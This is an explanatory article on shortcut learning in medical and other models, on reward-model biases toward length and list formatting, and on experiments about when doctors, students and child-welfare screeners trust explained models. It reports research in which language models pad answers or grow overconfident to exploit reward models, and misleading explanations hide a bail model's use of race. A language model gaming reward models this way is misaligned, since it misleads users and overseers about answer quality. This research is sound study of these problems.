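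Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* reports that the networks used differences in equipment and in the markers each site put on its X-rays. These differences can reveal which site took an X-ray, which helps predict a patient's habits if habits vary between sites. Suppose two sites have the same number of patients, and 60% avoid beer at one and 30% at the other. A network that recognised only the site would predict beer avoidance with an AUROC of 0.65, slightly higher than the real network achieved for beans.

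Some of the signal may also have come from the patients' bodies. *RoentMod* (2026) notes that networks can estimate age, sex and body size from medical images. All three could be related to drinking beer, in which case part of the correlation would also hold at other hospitals, but it would not be evidence about how beer affects knees.

Attempts to remove the shortcuts had little success. When the researchers prevented a network from using one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. A network could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. A developer who removes a meaningless feature and sees no loss of accuracy therefore can't conclude that the model now relies on meaningful ones.

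If a model predicted a plausible target from knee X-rays with the same AUROC as it predicts beer drinking, researchers could mistake the result for a discovery. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) lists a case in which scanner identity predicted hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy. Researchers who check pixel maps might not become suspicious either. The bean network also had pixel maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls spurious.

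### A shortcut can be hard to see

*Mask of Truth* (2025) looked for shortcuts by covering parts of medical images. If a network can still detect a disease when the relevant organ is hidden, it must be using something else. Accuracy under different masks gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays, but no such evidence for glaucoma, an eye disease that the networks had to detect in photographs of the back of the eye. The paper warns that a shortcut could still be present, because a network may look at the right region and use the wrong feature within it. In that case, a map of the pixels the network relies on would highlight the right region without revealing the shortcut.

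Decisions about care often create shortcuts in chest X-rays. *RoentMod* describes how intensive care patients and outpatients differ both in how their images look and in how ill they are. A model can then predict a diagnosis from a marker that identifies the ward, or from pacemakers, tubes and other devices.

*ShortKit-ML* gives the example of models that use chest drains to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so a patient with one has usually been diagnosed already. A model that relied on drains could score well on old hospital images and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. As with asthma, the feature reflects doctors' earlier decisions.

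### Length and formatting in reward models

Developers of language models often train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as people would. The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which one people preferred. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

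Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is meant to predict human preference, and length is one of many text features it can learn to use.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines data in which the answer people prefer is slightly longer, by 2.87 words on average. This figure does not control for other differences between the answers. A longer answer may contain more information, and readers may like the information rather than the length. Separating the two requires pairs of answers that differ in length but not in content.

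Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, produced such pairs by having a language model rewrite answers. They studied five features, including length, list formatting and jargon, with 100 questions for each. Three people compared each pair, and the majority choice was used. The researchers also tested reward models and general language models acting as judges. The models preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of cases and the version formatted as a list in 89.5%.

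The preference for lists was stronger but had more support from people. Reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. List formatting therefore predicts what people choose, even though it does not make an answer more accurate. Across all five features, the correlation with the reward model's choice averaged +0.36, while the correlation with people's choices averaged −0.12, so the models had on average learned to favour features that people slightly disliked when the content stayed the same.

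*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats other formatting cues, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text, as possible sources of bias.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers in which people had chosen the shorter, plainer one. Four models agreed with people on only 20% to 36% of the pairs, and the fifth on 51%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The researchers selected pairs in which style conflicted with human preference, so these figures measure how strongly style can mislead a reward model, not how often reward models are wrong overall.

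The sign of the length effect also varies between models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, for which an answer can be longer without being more or less correct. The correct answers averaged 171 words, padded versions of them 477, and wrong answers 184. Each model had to choose between the wrong answer and one of the two correct versions. An older model did no better than chance with the short correct answer but usually chose the padded one. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer over a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

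For one of these newer models, the apparent effect of length depends on which answers are compared. Its scores rose with length across a broad collection of answers, with a rank correlation of 0.27, but padding lowered an answer's score in the mathematics test. Although the results come from different kinds of questions, they are compatible, because the model could give higher scores for the content that longer answers usually contain and still give lower scores for extra words.

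Length is therefore partly a real signal and partly a spurious one. It helps a little in predicting which of two ordinary answers people will prefer, mainly because useful detail takes space, but it is almost no evidence that a padded answer is good. This distinction matters when a language model is trained against the scores, because it can lengthen its answers without adding information, which weakens the correlation that made length useful.

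Penalising length has side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with one of the newer reward models and subtracted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. The answers became shorter but more confident, and fewer were correct on a test of open-ended factual questions, although scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues explain that length, confidence and similar features are correlated, so suppressing one leads the model to exploit another. Fein and colleagues had found that all five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt.

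### Where the correlations came from

The cases differ in why the correlation existed, and this affects when it will fail.

| Correlation | Source | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and survival | Doctors' decisions about treatment | When predictions change who gets intensive care |
| Missing blood test and survival | Doctors' decisions about testing | When hospitals order tests differently |
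| Chest drain and collapsed lung | Doctors' decisions about treatment | In patients without a diagnosis |
| Side markers and COVID-19 | Researchers' choice of image sources | In almost any hospital |
| Clinical site and avoiding beer | Probably local habits, combined with hospitals' choice of equipment | At a new site or after a change of equipment |
| Patient's age and disease | A fairly stable fact | Where the disease affects age groups differently |
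| Longer answers and human preference | Partly a stable fact, since detail takes space | When a language model pads its answers |
| Shorter answers and high scores in newer reward models | Probably developers' selection of training data | When a correct answer is long |

Most of these correlations come from earlier decisions by doctors, researchers or developers, and none is a statistical coincidence. Hill and colleagues explicitly rejected chance as an explanation for the beer and bean results. To judge whether a correlation that comes from an earlier decision will last, a developer has to know who made the decision and whether the model will change it.

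These examples can't show how common the problem is, because researchers choose and publish striking cases and rarely write papers about models that rely on sensible features. Hill's group deliberately picked absurd targets, and Liu's group kept only pairs in which style and preference conflicted. But researchers found the asthma rule only because one method produced readable rules, and they might have overlooked a less surprising one. Estimating how often models rely on such correlations would require a sample of models chosen before researchers knew of any faults.

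## Experiments on whether people accept unexpected signs

The pneumonia project gave up its most accurate models because of one unexpected sign, the one for asthma. In 1999, Pazzani and Bay tested how people react to unexpected signs more generally. They chose baseball players' pay, a subject on which many American students have firm opinions.

### An equation that penalises triples

They fitted an ordinary linear regression to the 1992 salaries of 270 professional players, using eight statistics from the 1991 season. With salaries in thousands of dollars, the result was

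salary = −180 + 10 × runs + 5 × hits + 0.9 × on-base percentage + 15 × home runs + 14 × runs batted in − 0.8 × batting average − 18 × doubles − 39 × triples

Batting average, here on a scale from 0 to 1,000, measures how often a player's attempts end in a hit. A double is a hit that gets the batter to second base, and a triple gets him to third. Each of these three features is associated with higher pay when it is the only one in the model, but has a negative weight here because the eight statistics are correlated.

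A single adds $5,000 to the predicted salary. A double also counts as a hit, so it changes the prediction by 5 − 18 = −13, a loss of $13,000, leaving aside its effect on runs and averages. Pazzani and Bay point out that a player who took the equation literally would always stop at first base. Stepwise regression, which adds a feature only if it significantly improves the fit, still penalised triples:

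salary = −114 + 16 × runs + 17 × runs batted in − 59 × triples

### Two ways to remove the reversed signs

*Independent sign regression* finds the sign that each feature has alone. It then chooses the weights that minimise squared error, on condition that each weight keeps that sign or is zero. For baseball it gives

salary = −207 + 15 × runs + 0.8 × hits + 11 × home runs + 11 × runs batted in + 0.33 × batting average + 5 × doubles

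Triples drop out of the model, just as the number of rooms dropped out of the apartment model that had no negative weight. On-base percentage, which correlates 0.81 with batting average, also drops out. The method takes signs from the data, not from people's beliefs, so a feature that has an unexpected sign even when it is the only feature in the model will keep that sign.

*Mean coefficient regression* keeps every feature. It fits a separate model to each one and divides the resulting weights by the number of features. For standardised variables, the weight of feature j among p features is

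bⱼ = rⱼ / p

where rⱼ is the feature's correlation with the target. The baseball equation becomes

salary = −162 + 4 × runs + 2 × hits + 1.1 × on-base percentage + 10 × home runs + 3 × runs batted in + 1.2 × batting average + 9 × doubles + 16 × triples

Every sign is now what a fan would expect, but the method doesn't account for correlations between features. In the apartment example, floor area and number of rooms correlate 0.5 and 0.3 with price, so their weights would be 0.25 and 0.15. R² would be 0.195, compared with 0.278 for ordinary regression and 0.25 for the sign-constrained model. Even with two uncorrelated features, dividing by p would make each weight half its ordinary regression value. Pazzani and Bay overlook this when they write that the method would match ordinary regression if the features were uncorrelated.

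### What the students liked and what predicted well

The participants were 47 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, who said they were somewhat or very familiar with baseball. They received extra credit in an artificial intelligence course. Each student imagined being a player's agent and saw 15 equations one at a time, three from each of five methods. The students rated, from −3 to +3, how willing they would be to use each equation to roughly estimate a player's salary.

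The table compares their ratings with each method's typical error, measured as the square root of its mean squared error in *cross-validation*. This procedure divides the players into five groups. For each group, it trains a model on the other four and tests it on that group.

| Method | Mean rating | Features in the equation for all players | Reversed signs in that equation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
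| Mean coefficient regression | 0.85 | 8 | 0 | $983,000 |
| Independent sign regression | 0.60 | 6 | 0 | $925,000 |
| Stepwise regression without reversed signs | −0.11 | 2 | 0 | $913,000 |
| Ordinary regression | −0.82 | 8 | 3 | $935,000 |
| Stepwise regression | −1.09 | 3 | 1 | $915,000 |

The students most liked the equations that predicted worst, and least liked those from stepwise regression, which were among the most accurate. A user's willingness to adopt a model is therefore not a measure of its accuracy. Nobody told the students how well the equations predicted, and they could not have worked it out from the weights alone. Pazzani and Bay suspect that people look at the signs, and perhaps at the rough size of the weights, but cannot tell which of two similar equations fits better.

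The students rated mean coefficient regression only 0.25 points higher than independent sign regression, less than the 0.71 needed for statistical significance, so they may have had no real preference between the two. They rated both much higher than ordinary regression, mean coefficient regression by 1.67 points and independent sign regression by 1.42, although one of the two methods was less accurate than ordinary regression and the other was slightly more accurate.

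Factors other than signs also affected the students' ratings. Stepwise regression without reversed signs was rated below zero, 0.72 points lower than independent sign regression. Its equation for all players used only runs and runs batted in, and the students may have wanted to see hits and home runs too. Pazzani and Bay suggest that leaving out many features makes people less willing to use an equation. Because the methods differed in the number of features and the size of the weights as well as in the signs, the experiment can't show exactly how much a reversed sign lowers an equation's rating.

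The accuracy tests used five other data sets. The errors below are cross-validated mean squared errors in each data set's own units, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Data set | Reversed signs in ordinary regression | Error, ordinary | Error, independent sign | Error, mean coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 7 | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.297 |
| Car mileage | 4 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 30.8 |
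| Baseball salaries | 3 | 874,000 | 855,000 | 966,000 |
| Computer science departments | 1 | 0.244 | 0.213 | 0.605 |
| Housing costs | 3 | 23.7 | 27.6 | 57.2 |
| Pollution and mortality | 5 | 3,530 | 1,600 | 3,300 |

Forcing each feature to keep its own sign lowered the error on five of the six data sets, though barely for car mileage, and raised it by 16% on the sixth, housing. Mean coefficient regression was the worst method on every data set except pollution, where ordinary regression did worse.

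Overfitting seems to explain why the pollution and housing results differ. On the pollution data, ordinary regression's error was 895 in training but 3,530 on held-out cases, which indicates that it had fitted chance patterns. The constraint ruled out some of those patterns. On the housing data, ordinary regression's error was almost as low on held-out cases (23.7) as in training (21.9), and the constraint raised both errors by about four points. At least some of the reversed signs there, such as the negative weight on rooms, seem to have reflected real conditional associations, so a developer who removes them to please users makes the model less accurate.

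### Doctors and rules that run the wrong way

Two years earlier, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, studied rules for detecting early dementia. Their algorithm learned from patients' answers to two short memory and orientation tests, along with their age, sex and education. One of its rules classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

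Rules like this arise partly because the algorithm adds one condition at a time. By the time it adds the later conditions, few patients remain to learn from, so a chance pattern can look informative. Several conditions are often about equally informative, and the algorithm picks the best one by a tiny margin, whether or not it makes sense. Pazzani and colleagues cite an earlier search that found over 25,000 decision trees consistent with the same 20 training cases.

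The researchers added monotonicity constraints, so that a wrong answer could count only as evidence of impairment and a right answer only as evidence of normality. Over 50 random splits of the data, average accuracy was 90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without them. When the researchers reversed every constraint, accuracy fell to 88.1%. The doctors' expectations were therefore correct on the whole, and following them did not reduce average accuracy.

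Two neurologists then rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow each of 32 sets of rules in screening patients. Half of the sets were learned with the constraints.

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both neurologists preferred the constrained rules, but the first had worked on the project for about a year and knew that its aim was comprehensible rules. The second had no connection with the project and gave the constrained rules a rating of only 2.38 out of 10, so the expected directions made the rules less objectionable to this neurologist but not acceptable. Both neurologists' ratings were more closely related to the number of conditions that went against the expected direction than to the length of the rules.

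A later paper by the same researchers, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added a second medical problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. Constrained rules were again at least as accurate as unconstrained ones, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), Vallon, Overman and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models. They used records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict survival after ten years. Five clinicians said how each feature should affect survival if the others stayed fixed, and the group settled on nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never raise survival. An unconstrained model built from many decision trees broke these expectations even with more than 68,000 training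 cases. For instance, its predicted survival sometimes rose with a more advanced stage. A version constrained to meet the expectations had the same AUROC, 0.77. In repeated tests, the constraints improved performance with 100 or 200 training cases and made no difference with more.

Six clinicians then compared the two kinds of model for 216 patients, 36 each, without being told how the models differed. For each patient, they saw two charts of SHAP contributions and chose the one that seemed to show the better prediction. They chose the constrained model more often when the contributions differed more, and each additional unit of difference multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.34. This is modest evidence, because there were only six clinicians and only one judged each patient. The two kinds of model also performed about equally well on average, so the choices can't show that the clinicians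 could recognise a more accurate model.

### Trust in a model that never changes

These tests changed the models along with what people saw, whereas Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, kept the model fixed and changed only the explanation. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most clearly rejected race and gender, and they most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failure to appear in court.

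The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the wanted features. It was about 83% accurate at predicting whether defendants would flee or commit another crime. They also wrote three sets of simple rules that imitated its predictions almost perfectly while using different features. Each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the imitations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

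| What the student saw | Names race and gender | Names jail and missed court dates | Agrees with the model | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

An explanation that imitates a model's predictions can leave out race because other features carry much of the same information. In the simplest version of Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, two features are always equal. The model uses the forbidden feature and the explanation uses the permitted one, so their predictions match in every case.

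With only about ten students in each group, the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between about 10% and 70% is far too large for that. The students had good reason to reject a bail model that used race, but they had no access to the model, so they applied that standard to the explanation instead. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent this. When six other students could explore the model interactively, including its rules for different races, only one trusted it.

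The experiment in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* kept the same named features and added other material. Participants judged a model's decisions about candidates for the bar exam. Some saw only a candidate's profile, the decision and basic facts about the model's origin. Others also saw accuracy statistics, and a third group saw charts and profiles of similar candidates as well. The added material led participants to support discriminatory models, which suggests that hiding an objectionable feature is only one of several ways to win people's trust.

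### Giving people a reason for the sign

Unexpected signs can sometimes be explained. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained models to tell one-star from five-star Amazon reviews and looked for words whose signs seemed wrong. "Problems" predicts a good review because satisfied customers write "no more problems". "Fit" predicts a bad review of a car part because customers mention the fit mostly when a part does not fit.

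Three hundred people, in six groups of 50, judged such words. Without help, they identified the correct sign half of the time, no better than guessing. In only 25% of cases did they both get the sign right and agree that the model should treat the word as strong evidence. Yet leaving out any of these words made the model significantly less accurate.

One group saw a pie chart of how many reviews with the word were positive and how many were negative. Compared with people who had no help, this group made more correct judgments but did not find the tool more helpful or trust the system more. Understanding and trust improved only when the chart came with example reviews or typical phrases. People evidently wanted to know why the word had that sign, which they could not learn from a count of reviews.

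The same remedy would fail for the baseball equation. "Problems" has a surprising sign even when it is the only feature in the model, so a simple chart supports the model. A chart of salaries against triples would instead show pay rising with triples, which would confirm the students' suspicions. To justify the negative weight, a developer would have to compare players who differ in triples but are alike in the other seven statistics. That comparison is harder to show, and there may be few such players.

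People may also object to something the model does not imply. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), one participant concluded that three features' values must be too low and should rise because the features had contributed negatively. But the sign of a feature's contribution does not show whether a higher value would raise the prediction.

### Explanations, prior beliefs and accuracy

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants who disagreed with what an explanation showed about a feature took this as evidence against the prediction, though some changed their minds about the feature instead. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an image classification experiment in which people who saw implausible explanations underestimated the system's accuracy compared with people who saw plausible ones.

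In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had laypeople play an investment game and asked property professionals to estimate listing prices for real German apartments. Explanations that showed features' contributions changed how both groups weighed information. But people showed confirmation bias, more readily accepting what fitted their existing views, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate.

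This bias does not appear in every recent experiment. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested explanations that contained information both for and against a participant's judgment. Participants considered them useful, but the explanations did not improve the detection of false claims. Participants mostly kept their first decision whatever explanation they saw, so there was no strong evidence that these explanations reinforced prior beliefs.

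In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people estimated how likely it was that someone was over 21, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. They changed their estimates at least as much when the recommendation strongly contradicted their first estimate as when it mildly contradicted it, and hardly at all when it confirmed a confident estimate. So contradiction by itself does not make people ignore a system. However, the AI gave no reasons for its recommendations, and people may dismiss a conflicting reason more easily than a conflicting answer.

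People should change their minds when the system is right, but explanations often don't help them judge whether it is. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched to the AI's answer when it contradicted their own. Among people with no previous experience of AI who read a text explanation, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Experienced users were better at telling good advice from bad, with 51.1% switching when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong, but they also rejected more good advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by language models made people rely more on predictions, to a large extent on wrong ones, and did not change the accuracy of their decisions.

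People can prefer advice that reasons from their own values even when they disagree with its conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion that would mean less time with their children. One adviser matched both the participant's values and the decision those values favoured, one matched only the decision, and one argued from the participant's values to the opposite decision. When choosing which adviser to ask, participants most often picked the one that shared their values but reached the opposite decision (40% of the time). The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study measured only preference. This preference was weaker when participants considered letting the advisers do other tasks. When the task meant acting on the participant's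 behalf, 38% of choices rejected all three advisers.

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat agreement with users' reasoning as a goal in its own right. They argue that systems for high-stakes decisions should reason as their users do, and report that many users call this "essential" when the reasons for a decision matter to them. Their proposal also requires that the system be accurate and report its reasoning faithfully. Mean coefficient regression would fail the accuracy requirement, and the misleading bail explanations would fail the faithfulness requirement, although people liked both.

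### From students to professionals

Like professionals, the baseball students knew the subject and had clear expectations about the direction of effects, so their ratings are reasonable evidence that people find a model less acceptable when a sign conflicts with such expectations. The neurologists and cancer specialists tended to react the same way, and child welfare screeners have raised similar objections to a tool they might use at work.

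The ratings don't measure how strongly professionals would react or what they would do next. The students never estimated a salary, received no feedback and had nothing to lose from a bad equation. A real agent who saw one equation predict salaries more accurately than another over several seasons might come to tolerate its penalty for triples. Professionals also usually see a prediction for one case and the contributions of a few features, rather than the whole equation, and they often know facts about the case that the model lacks.

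Experts may also misjudge explanations by treating agreement with their expectations as accuracy. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), a survey of clinicians, categorized comments about explanations as "accurate" if the explanation matched the clinicians' expectations and "inaccurate" if it did not. Neither category required anyone to check what the model had used.

Professionals can also have good reasons to reject an accurate model. Pazzani and Bay give the example of credit scoring, where a lender who refuses a loan has to explain why. A score that fell as income rose would be hard to defend to an applicant, even if it predicted repayment well.

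## Field studies of professionals using explained models

US child protection agencies received 4.3 million reports of possible abuse or neglect in 2018. Screeners, who are usually social workers, judge each report from a short description and the family's records. An unnecessary investigation can harm an innocent family, while a missed case can leave a child in danger.

Zytek and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in the Colorado county that was introducing the child welfare model with 461 features. The model is a lasso regression that estimates a child's risk of removal from home, which screeners see as a score from 1 to 20. The researchers first watched the screeners work without the model. A team spent five to ten minutes on each case, much of it listing "risk factors" and "protective factors" and weighing them against each other. A display of feature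 contributions therefore closely resembles what the screeners already did.

### From a bare score to an explained one

In a simulated session, three teams each decided seven to nine past referrals. They were shown the model's score for each referral but no explanation of it. All three teams had reservations about the model. When the researchers asked one team whether a score had made them reconsider, the team said it had not and that they were just surprised it was so low. Another team went back to the family's history to work out why a score was high.

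The researchers then built Sibyl, a set of displays to accompany the score. The main one shows each feature's contribution as a red bar if it raises the risk and a blue bar if it lowers it. Twelve data and social scientists with no screening experience tested Sibyl first, followed by 13 of the screeners, who completed 73 case analyses. The screeners called the contributions display helpful in 91.8% of these analyses. They called no other display helpful in more than 20.5%, and nobody called a ranking of the features' overall importance helpful.

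The screeners, who were best able to question a feature, reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 15.6% of cases, compared with 46.4% for the non-experts. One non-expert did not understand a case description and deferred to the model completely.

### The missing birth dates

One screener saw a long blue bar, which meant a lower score, next to a feature recording that two parents had no date of birth on file, and remarked, "which I can't imagine is protective". Zytek and colleagues later used the comment as an example in their taxonomy of features. Neither paper establishes why the feature lowered the score. The following explanations are only possibilities, based on how such models and their data work.

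The way agencies complete their records can affect what a feature indicates. In *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) describe a closely related Colorado model. They warn that birth dates may be missing when a call comes in, and that workers may fill in some details about a household only during an investigation. If the training data contain the completed records, the presence of a birth date may partly indicate that the case became serious.

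| Parents' birth dates in the final record (invented data) | Children | Removed from home |
|---|---|---|
| Still missing, because workers closed the case quickly | 700 | 7 (1%) |
| Filled in during a longer investigation | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 67 (6.7%) |

A model trained on the final records would treat missing dates as a strong sign of low risk. But at the time of a new call, all 1,000 children have missing dates, so the model would predict a 1% risk for a group whose real risk is 6.7%. Vaithianathan and colleagues say they looked for such features, using time stamps where they could, so they may have avoided the problem. A developer could check by comparing removal rates between children whose dates were missing at the time of the call and children whose dates were not.

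Failed matching is a related possibility. The county's system linked people to their earlier records only if their names, social security numbers and birth dates all matched, so it could miss the history of a parent whose birth date wasn't recorded. This would lower the score through the features for past referrals, but it wouldn't explain a negative weight on the missing dates themselves. Among families with no recorded history, those with missing dates are the most likely to have a history the system missed, which should make the weight positive. The weight could still be negative if incomplete records also stopped the system from linking children to their later removals.

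A third possible explanation is the target, removal, which is a decision by the authorities rather than a direct measure of harm. They may find it harder to act when they can't identify the parents, in which case missing dates would make removal less likely without making the child safer. Alternatively, a caller who doesn't know the parents may have seen only a minor incident, and the child may really be in less danger. Vaithianathan and colleagues call removal a "proxy" and checked it against later fatal and near-fatal incidents, which were 3.9 times as likely for children who scored above 16 as for others. The score as a whole is related to real danger, but this doesn't justify the sign of any single feature.

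Correlated features could also be responsible. If two parents have missing birth dates, the record must list at least two parents. Allegheny County (2019) published the variables in an older Pennsylvania model, including whether a referral lists no parents, two parents or more than two. If children with two listed parents are removed less often and the lasso dropped the feature for having two listed parents, the birth-date feature could partly stand in for it. The county's report acknowledges that even a regression is hard to interpret with so many correlated factors.

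Finally, the screener may have misread the display. Sibyl originally showed yes-or-no features as a statement followed by "True" or "False", which one participant found hard to interpret. Suppose missing dates add 0.10 to the predicted risk and 30% of children have two parents with missing dates. For a child whose parents' dates are *not* missing, the contribution is

0.10 × (0 − 0.30) = −0.03

which would appear as a blue bar beside the words "2 parents have missing date of birth". Both papers treat the statement as true in this case, so this is a less likely explanation.

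The blue bar looks the same whether the sign came from record-keeping or from the feature being a proxy for a two-parent household. The screener was right to be suspicious in the first case, but the prediction may have been sound in the second.

### Food aid

Screeners were also puzzled by features recording whether a family received food aid, which seemed unrelated to the risk. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Among children whose scores the screeners could not see, those in families on food stamps had significantly more hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment. Receiving food aid therefore predicted harm in that county, probably because it indicates poverty.

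Such features are common in these models. Of the 460 predictors available to the Douglas County model, 218 described participation in public benefit programmes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports a concern that benefit records in the Allegheny model increase the scrutiny of poor families, while the model's creators say that greater accuracy might justify using the records. That concern applies even if the records are predictive, whereas the Colorado screeners doubted that there was any connection, although one of them listed "benefits" among the risk factors that had increased their trust in the model.

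### Reasons for trust and distrust

After each case, Zytek and colleagues asked the screeners how much they trusted the prediction and why. They sorted 53 answers by theme, 41 from cases with at least moderate trust and 12 from cases with little or none.

| Reason | Answers |
|---|---|
| **At least moderate trust** | |
| The score agreed with the screener's intuition | 10 |
| General comments about seeing risk and protective factors | 8 |
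| Specific factors in the display | 8 |
| The explanation gave more information or understanding | 6 |
| The number of factors listed | 5 |
| The explanation agreed with the screener's intuition | 3 |
| The display for changing values | 1 |
| **Little or no trust** | |
| The model had not considered a key factor | 3 |
| The score disagreed with the screener's intuition | 3 |
| The weighting of factors seemed wrong | 2 |
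| Something in the information was confusing | 2 |
| The screener wanted more information | 2 |

The most common single reason screeners gave for trusting a score was that it agreed with their intuition. That is understandable, but a score that screeners trust only when they agree with it cannot correct their mistakes. Screeners also referred to the factors in the contributions display in 21 answers. Five of these answers mentioned only how many factors were listed, which is poor evidence that a prediction is right.

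Some of the distrust was reasonable. One screener objected that a case was a matter for the police, not child protection. The Douglas County developers told their own staff that the score reflected only the family's history, not the current allegation, so a screener who has read the allegation may well have decisive information that the model lacks. In one of the two answers about weighting, the screener thought leaving young children alone was still a concern despite the family's past involvement with the agency.

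Zytek and colleagues write in their later paper that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features themselves. The 12 answers support this only loosely. Five concern a missing factor or a factor's weight, and three simply disagree with the score. Zytek and colleagues may have drawn on conversations and observations not included in these counts.

The study's design also affected the answers. The case descriptions were real, but the researchers generated the feature values artificially to protect privacy. This mixture may have caused the discrepancies between the referral and the tool that one screener complained about. Because the cases had no real outcomes, the researchers could not measure whether anyone made better decisions with Sibyl. The screeners reported their own trust, and because there were only 13 of them, one person's habits could noticeably change the counts.

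### What screeners did when they disagreed

Zytek and colleagues saw no sign of experts using explanations to find and correct a model's errors, as researchers often hope they will. Screeners who thought the model was wrong about a case tended to disregard its score. They had only minutes for each decision, analysed every case themselves anyway and treated the model as an extra warning. They asked how the model worked internally only once, and even then they mostly wanted a broad overview.

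An unexpected sign can therefore go uncorrected. Disregarding the score may protect one child from an error, but the developers do not learn of the problem, and the same feature will affect the next case. The county's officials thought some displays could be useful outside live decisions, such as for reviewing unusual predictions afterwards, when there is more time to investigate.

The display for changing a feature's value made participants more likely to read correlations as causes, though the paper does not report how many did. The display also let users create impossible cases, such as by changing a child's age without changing the matching age band.

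### Clinicians and lenders

Heart specialists reacted similarly in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026). Haas, Högemann and Thomas interviewed 15 German professionals, including 12 cardiologists, about a prototype that predicts when heart failure is about to worsen. Each participant saw one patient's prediction with three explanations: SHAP contributions, a table of changes that would lower the risk, and a short rule based on two blood values.

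Twelve of the 15 ranked the contributions first, and ten said the contributions matched their own reasoning. One cardiologist had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and it did. But matching participants' reasoning wasn't enough to make an explanation useful. Ten participants criticised the two-value rule as too simple or obvious, and one said they didn't need an AI to repeat what they already knew.

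Some participants again read the table of changes causally. Six saw it as a possible guide to treatment, and one said it showed which therapies to pursue. Others warned that a colleague might give a blood transfusion just to raise the haemoglobin value, or pointed out that doctors can't directly change NT-proBNP. Two experienced cardiologists had checked the case and its explanations for plausibility beforehand, so the study can't show how specialists would react to a sign they found absurd.

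*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 hospital nurses and physicians about a model that predicts which patients will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Contributions again had the strongest positive effects on self-reported trust and understanding. However, all five cases were synthetic patients whom the model rated as high-risk, and a clinician had confirmed that they looked high-risk. More trust was therefore appropriate, but the explanations might equally have increased trust in a wrong prediction.

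Professionals may prefer evidence they can examine themselves. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows the development of a system that estimates infants' risk of cerebral palsy from video. The developers had assumed that clinicians wanted technical explanations of how it worked, but found that they wanted something to compare with their own judgement. One idea was to mark the parts of a video that suggested a higher risk, so that clinicians could watch them again and decide whether they agreed. Clinicians could not check a missing birth date this way, because there is nothing more to look at.

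Seeing outcomes can also change people's expectations. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), an interview study of credit scoring in Kenya, practitioners had learned that high income was not the most predictive feature and had come to value less obvious signals, such as one phone being used for 20 loan applications in ten days. These practitioners build models and see who repays, so their experience may not carry over to a screener who sees only a score and a list of bars.

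### A trial that measured harm

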